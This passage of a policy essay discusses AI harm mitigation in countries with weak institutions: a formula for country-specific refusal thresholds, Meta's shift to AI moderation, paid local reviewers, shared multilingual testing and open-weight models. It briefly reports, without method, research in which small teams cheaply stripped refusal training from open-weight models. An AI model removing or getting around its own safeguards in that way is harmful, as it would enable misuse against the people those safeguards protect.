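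Those examples need police, money and independent courts, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation depends on institutional capacity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared "we" are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." That is harder to believe of the African police forces that told INTERPOL they lacked tools and specialised staff. If downstream defence matters most, people in countries with weak institutions get the least protection.

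In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) questioned whether AI is a normal technology and supported extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their best reply in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government does badly, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended. But they argue that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, which rival developers can get past within months. If so, the weakness of institutions is a reason to start strengthening them now. Much of the work, such as paying people to report software flaws, also helps against attackers who use no AI.

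This reply is strongest for a country like the United States, which has the money to improve its defences if politicians agree to spend it. It offers little to a woman in Ethiopia who receives a threat this week. It also applies more to determined attackers than to casual ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model's refusals can hinder casual misuse. Many of the X users who used Grok to undress women in photos were probably casual offenders, and a refusal would have stopped most of them.

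Downstream defences also don't have to be local. Several that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against fraudulent emails come from global companies and can protect people in Addis Ababa too.

| Defence | Who supplies it | Does it need a strong local institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Email company | No, but it has to understand the language |
| Browser warning about a malicious site | Browser maker | No |
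| Security built into the operating system | Phone or computer maker | No, but the device must be new enough to receive updates |
| Security training | Employer | Yes |
| Freezing a fraudulent payment | Bank, sometimes with a court order | Yes |
| Arresting the sender | Police | Yes |

For defences that do need local institutions, strengthening the state may not be enough. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* criticises research on AI governance for rarely asking whether a state's capacity reaches households. A country can have a good cybersecurity agency but nobody for a family to call when it has lost its savings.

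AI could supply some of the missing capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers' predictions that AI will cut the cost of monitoring and help governments when their staff are overwhelmed. For example, software could sort the 59 child-abuse referrals Mozambique receives each working day, though an officer would still have to find the child. Most of these benefits are forecasts, so the substitutes that companies could adopt now deserve closer attention.

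### Stricter models in riskier places

A company could make its chatbot refuse more readily in countries where institutions are less able to limit the harm. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *h* the harm it would do without any institutions, *r* the share of that harm that local institutions would prevent or repair, and *b* the benefit of answering a harmless request. Refusing does more good than harm if:

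*p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 100 times *b*. If institutions prevent 80% of the harm, the chatbot should refuse once the chance of harm exceeds 4.8%. If they prevent only 20%, the threshold falls to 1.2%. This is the argument for stricter models in countries with weak institutions.

But an answer can also be worth more where institutions are weak. Someone who asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous may be suicidal, or may be a parent whose child has swallowed some pills in a town without a clinic. A parent in London could phone a doctor instead. If the answer is worth four times as much in the town, the threshold returns to 4.8%. Weak institutions therefore justify refusing more often mainly when a request has little legitimate value, such as undressing a stranger in a photograph. A model should refuse those requests everywhere.

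Location is also a poor guide to danger. The scammers behind Klub Romantis were very likely in Cambodia and their victims were in Indonesia, so making a chatbot stricter for Indonesian users would not have affected the scammers. The scammers could also have hidden their location.

No company seems to have published a trial of refusal levels that vary with the strength of a country's institutions. A company can change a threshold at almost no expense, but a stricter one would leave more of its users' questions unanswered, and some safeguards already block more harmless text in African languages than in English. The Kenyan High Court is considering whether treating some regions worse than others is discrimination, and a company that made its product worse for Ethiopians as a group might face the same question.

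### Can AI do the moderators' work?

Software can read posts at any hour in many languages, and it spares people from watching violent videos all day. Meta is already replacing much of its human review with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI did half of the company's content review. Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from a Chinese news site, added that the change could save billions of dollars a year and that people usually handle appeals.

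Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when acting on content that breaks its rules, and found 10% more violations. These averages could hide bad results in small languages. Suppose the systems made 20% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in the languages that supplied nine-tenths of the test, and 50% more in the other languages. If the reviewers made mistakes equally often in both groups, the systems would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

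Some Meta employees dispute the company's account. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to dislike the systems that replaced them, but they can also see mistakes that outsiders can't.

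No outsider seems to have tested Meta's new systems language by language. The closest independent evidence comes from AfriGuard. Its results suggest that a company using a leading commercial model can probably extend basic moderation to Amharic or Hausa, but not necessarily to Tigrinya.

Whether AI improves moderation also depends on what it replaces. A model that reads Tamil directly may well do better than reviewers who see only a machine translation. In late 2021, Facebook had no automatic detection of hate speech in Tigrinya, so even a mediocre system would have helped. Replacing the experienced Burmese team would be much riskier. Companies also need people to teach the software new slang. If Kenyans start using a different song to incite hatred, somebody has to notice and label the posts.

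Campaigners fear that Meta will make the savings in the places with the least influence over it. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* objects that Meta's 8,000 job cuts, announced in May 2026, included platform safety staff. It cites X as a warning. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and cut much of its safety staff, researchers found that use of slurs for gay men rose by 58% and of slurs for transgender people by 62%. X also restored banned accounts and loosened its moderation, so staff cuts can explain only part of the rise.

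### Hiring people who know the place

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, relies mainly on human moderators. It assigns them to posts in their own language and applies rules suited to each country, so a Tanzanian would normally judge Tanzanian Kiswahili. Elswah and colleagues found this approach promising and reported high user satisfaction, but the site has only three million users. Facebook had six times as many in Myanmar alone in 2018. Nobody has shown that the method works for a platform of that size, or measured how many mistakes JamiiForums makes.

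For urgent cases, though, a large company would need only a few reviewers for each language. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time staff once holidays are included. At $1,000 a month each, the top of the range that Accenture paid Burmese-speaking reviewers, their wages would be $60,000 a year. Covering fifty languages would cost $3 million a year. If better pay, supervision and counselling quadrupled that, the total would be $12 million, a small fraction of the billions that Meta could save through automation. One reviewer per shift could not read all of Facebook's Amharic posts, but could handle the most serious threats or the few chatbot conversations that software flags.

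The main objection to local review is that governments can pressure local people. Tanzania's communications regulator suspended JamiiForums' licence for 90 days in September 2025, shortly before the election, over posts about the president. In 2020 a court convicted the site's co-founder, Maxence Melo, of obstructing an investigation after he refused to hand over users' data. A foreign company can reduce the danger by hiring native speakers who live abroad, as Facebook did in Dublin. Those reviewers are safer but may miss recent slang and local disputes.

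A company can also pay local organisations to interpret and report threats. Meta's trusted partners worked without pay and often waited weeks for a reply. A contract could pay each organisation for its time and require the company to respond to reports of threats to life within, say, 24 hours. Meta replied quickly to its Ukrainian partners, which suggests that such a deadline is feasible. If each of the 465 partners received $50,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the programme would cost about $23 million a year.

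The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making this a duty. It requires platforms to prioritize reports from trusted flaggers approved by national regulators, but it sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require payment. Elsewhere, a company can end the arrangement if it becomes inconvenient.

A partner organisation that depends on Meta's money may hesitate to criticise Meta, and some governments treat foreign funding as evidence of disloyalty. An independently managed fund that several companies pay into would help with the first problem but not the second. Partners also cannot arrest anyone. Adams and colleagues argue that civil society can make harms visible but cannot replace an accountable state, and that it needs resources and access to information even to make harms visible.

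### Sharing the cost of testing

Few countries can test every new model in their own languages, so several organisations want to pool the work. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at India's AI summit in February 2026. The network's founding partners include Digital Futures Lab and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance. Its five first-year projects cover tests of multilingual AI, a classification of gender-related harms, advice for governments that buy AI, evaluation methods, and AI tools for health workers. The network does not seem to have published a budget or staff numbers.

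Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that organisations close to users can find problems that laboratories miss. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some African languages, for example, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot may not recognise that she needs urgent care. If one organisation adds such phrases to a shared test, every provider can use it, and each country does not have to discover the fault separately.

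The speakers also raised doubts. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful local testing could extend to thousands of languages. Masakhane's African Language Hub, for example, works on 50 of the more than 2,000 languages documented in Africa. Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras institute warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said companies face "no penalty of not being safe", which means they can ignore a bad result.

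Governments could use their purchasing to impose a penalty. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can refuse any product that fails a test in the languages its patients speak, and several governments could agree on the same requirement. Adams and colleagues recommend this kind of coordination among countries of the Global South. It would give Ethiopia some of the bargaining power that Brazil has on its own, but it would not affect products that people choose for themselves, such as ChatGPT.

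The non-profit Partnership on AI has made broader proposals. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, drew on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. "Assurance" means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Dias advises developing countries to:

- decide which systems and risks to check, starting from a national risk assessment
- choose methods that suit local conditions, such as audits or certificates
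- invest in skills, equipment and lasting funding
- set the criteria a system must meet
- cooperate with other countries

Adapting even one test takes a lot of work. A common American test of bias does not cover caste, so Indian evaluators checked its questions by hand and removed, changed or added some. People then confirmed that the questions made sense in India, software translated them into seven languages, and human translators checked the results. The team also had to develop new scoring methods before its first experiment. Access to commercial models can also cost thousands of dollars, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models.

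Dias suggests starting with easier work, including checks on organisations instead of models. For example, asking a company how many Tigrinya reviewers it employs doesn't require a data centre. The answer would not show how well the reviewers do their work, but it would still be informative if the number were zero.

National institutes have had little money for this. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, set aside 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of the programme's budget. The task force that became Britain's AI institute started with £100 million, roughly 50 times as much. India's institute is designed to work through universities and other partners, which may let it do more with the money. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes, but no budget or staff count for its own institute seems to be public.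 India and Kenya both supported the network at its launch, where Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called it "timely but also late".

### Conditions for launching a product

A company could also wait to launch a product until a country is ready for it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose that developers measure how well a country could handle misuse of AI, and use the results to choose tests, set refusal thresholds and decide where to deploy. They group the measures under three headings:

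- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the immediate response, including emergency services and how quickly organisations install patches.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term preparation, such as training cybersecurity staff.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework only on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. They did not calculate an overall score, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia's results were good enough because there was no standard to compare them with. They found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. If such data are hard to find for Australia, they will be harder to find for Ethiopia, and a national score for cyberattacks would not measure whether a helpline answers at night.

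Conditions for one feature in one language would be easier to check. Before offering an Amharic companion chatbot, for instance, a company could require that the chatbot refuse harmful requests almost as reliably as in English, that an Amharic-speaking reviewer be on duty, and that staff have phoned the local helpline at night and reached someone. The company can meet the first two conditions itself. If nobody answers the phone, it could pay for more counsellors or limit the feature to users who have named a trusted contact. No major AI company seems to have published conditions like these, and a company that adopted them alone could lose customers to a less careful rival. A regulator could apply the same conditions to every company, but many of the countries concerned lack a regulator that could enforce them.

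The strongest objection to withdrawing AI models from countries with weak institutions is that people there would lose the benefits. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies eight non-profit projects in seven countries. PROMPTS, a text-message health service, reaches about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. FarmerChat advises about 15,000 farmers in languages that include Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Both use large language models, and services like these might have to close or switch to something worse if developers withdrew their models from every country with a low rule-of-law score.

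User numbers do not measure gains in the women's health or the farmers' income. The researchers also chose projects that were already operating, which leaves out those that failed, and two of the researchers had worked on three of the eight projects. But the interviews suggest that local staff and subject experts mattered more for safety in these projects than technical skill did. They adapted the answers, supervised the systems and knew the users. A developer could therefore require anyone who builds a sensitive service on its model to provide such people. This seems better than withholding access, because it would keep the service available and add some of the missing capacity.

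Wiaterek and colleagues likewise reject the idea that safety and development conflict. They cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, which spread partly because users trusted its security and the institutions behind it. Their example supports spending on safety before a launch, but it doesn't settle how long people should wait for a useful product. If a company waits too long, people may turn to products with fewer protections, including models that no company supervises.

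### When no company runs the model

Nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. No reviewer sees the conversation, and no company can suggest a helpline or warn the police. The downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but Bernardi and colleagues cite research in which small teams cheaply removed the training that makes models refuse, and some developers release models without safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how safely leading models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

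Narayanan and Kapoor say that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If a provider tightens refusals or delays a launch, institutions therefore gain only a few months to prepare for capable attackers. That is enough time to patch a browser, but not to train a police unit or replace a bank's old servers.

Everyday misuse is easier to limit. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some skill, so most casual offenders will probably keep using hosted apps. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can filter requests and close accounts. App stores and payment companies can cut off a nudifying app whichever model it uses. Open-weight models also help people in countries with weak institutions. A hospital in Addis Ababa can run one without sending patients' conversations to an American company, and researchers can adapt one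 to languages that large providers neglect.

Skilled attackers are the harder problem, and they can choose the countries with the weakest defences. In 2022, before capable chatbots were widely available, a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. The government declared a national emergency, and the damage came to about 2.4% of annual GDP, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Costa Rica is a stable democracy with a higher income than most countries in the Global South, so a poorer country might recover more slowly.

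*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes incident response and resilience among the main parts of risk management, particularly where prevention is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor originally stressed resilience against possible catastrophes, but later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer about its role in more diffuse risks. These include fraud and harassment, which are the risks people in most markets where AI is deployed are most likely to encounter.

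A country with weak institutions can start with defences that don't require many of them to work together. For example, a central bank could require banks to hold unusually large transfers to new recipients for a day. This would delay some legitimate payments, and scammers would try to avoid the hold by splitting transfers into smaller amounts. But the rule needs only one competent regulator and a few dozen banks, while catching the scammer might take police, prosecutors and courts in two countries. The rule also works whether the scammer used ChatGPT, an open-weight model or no AI at all.
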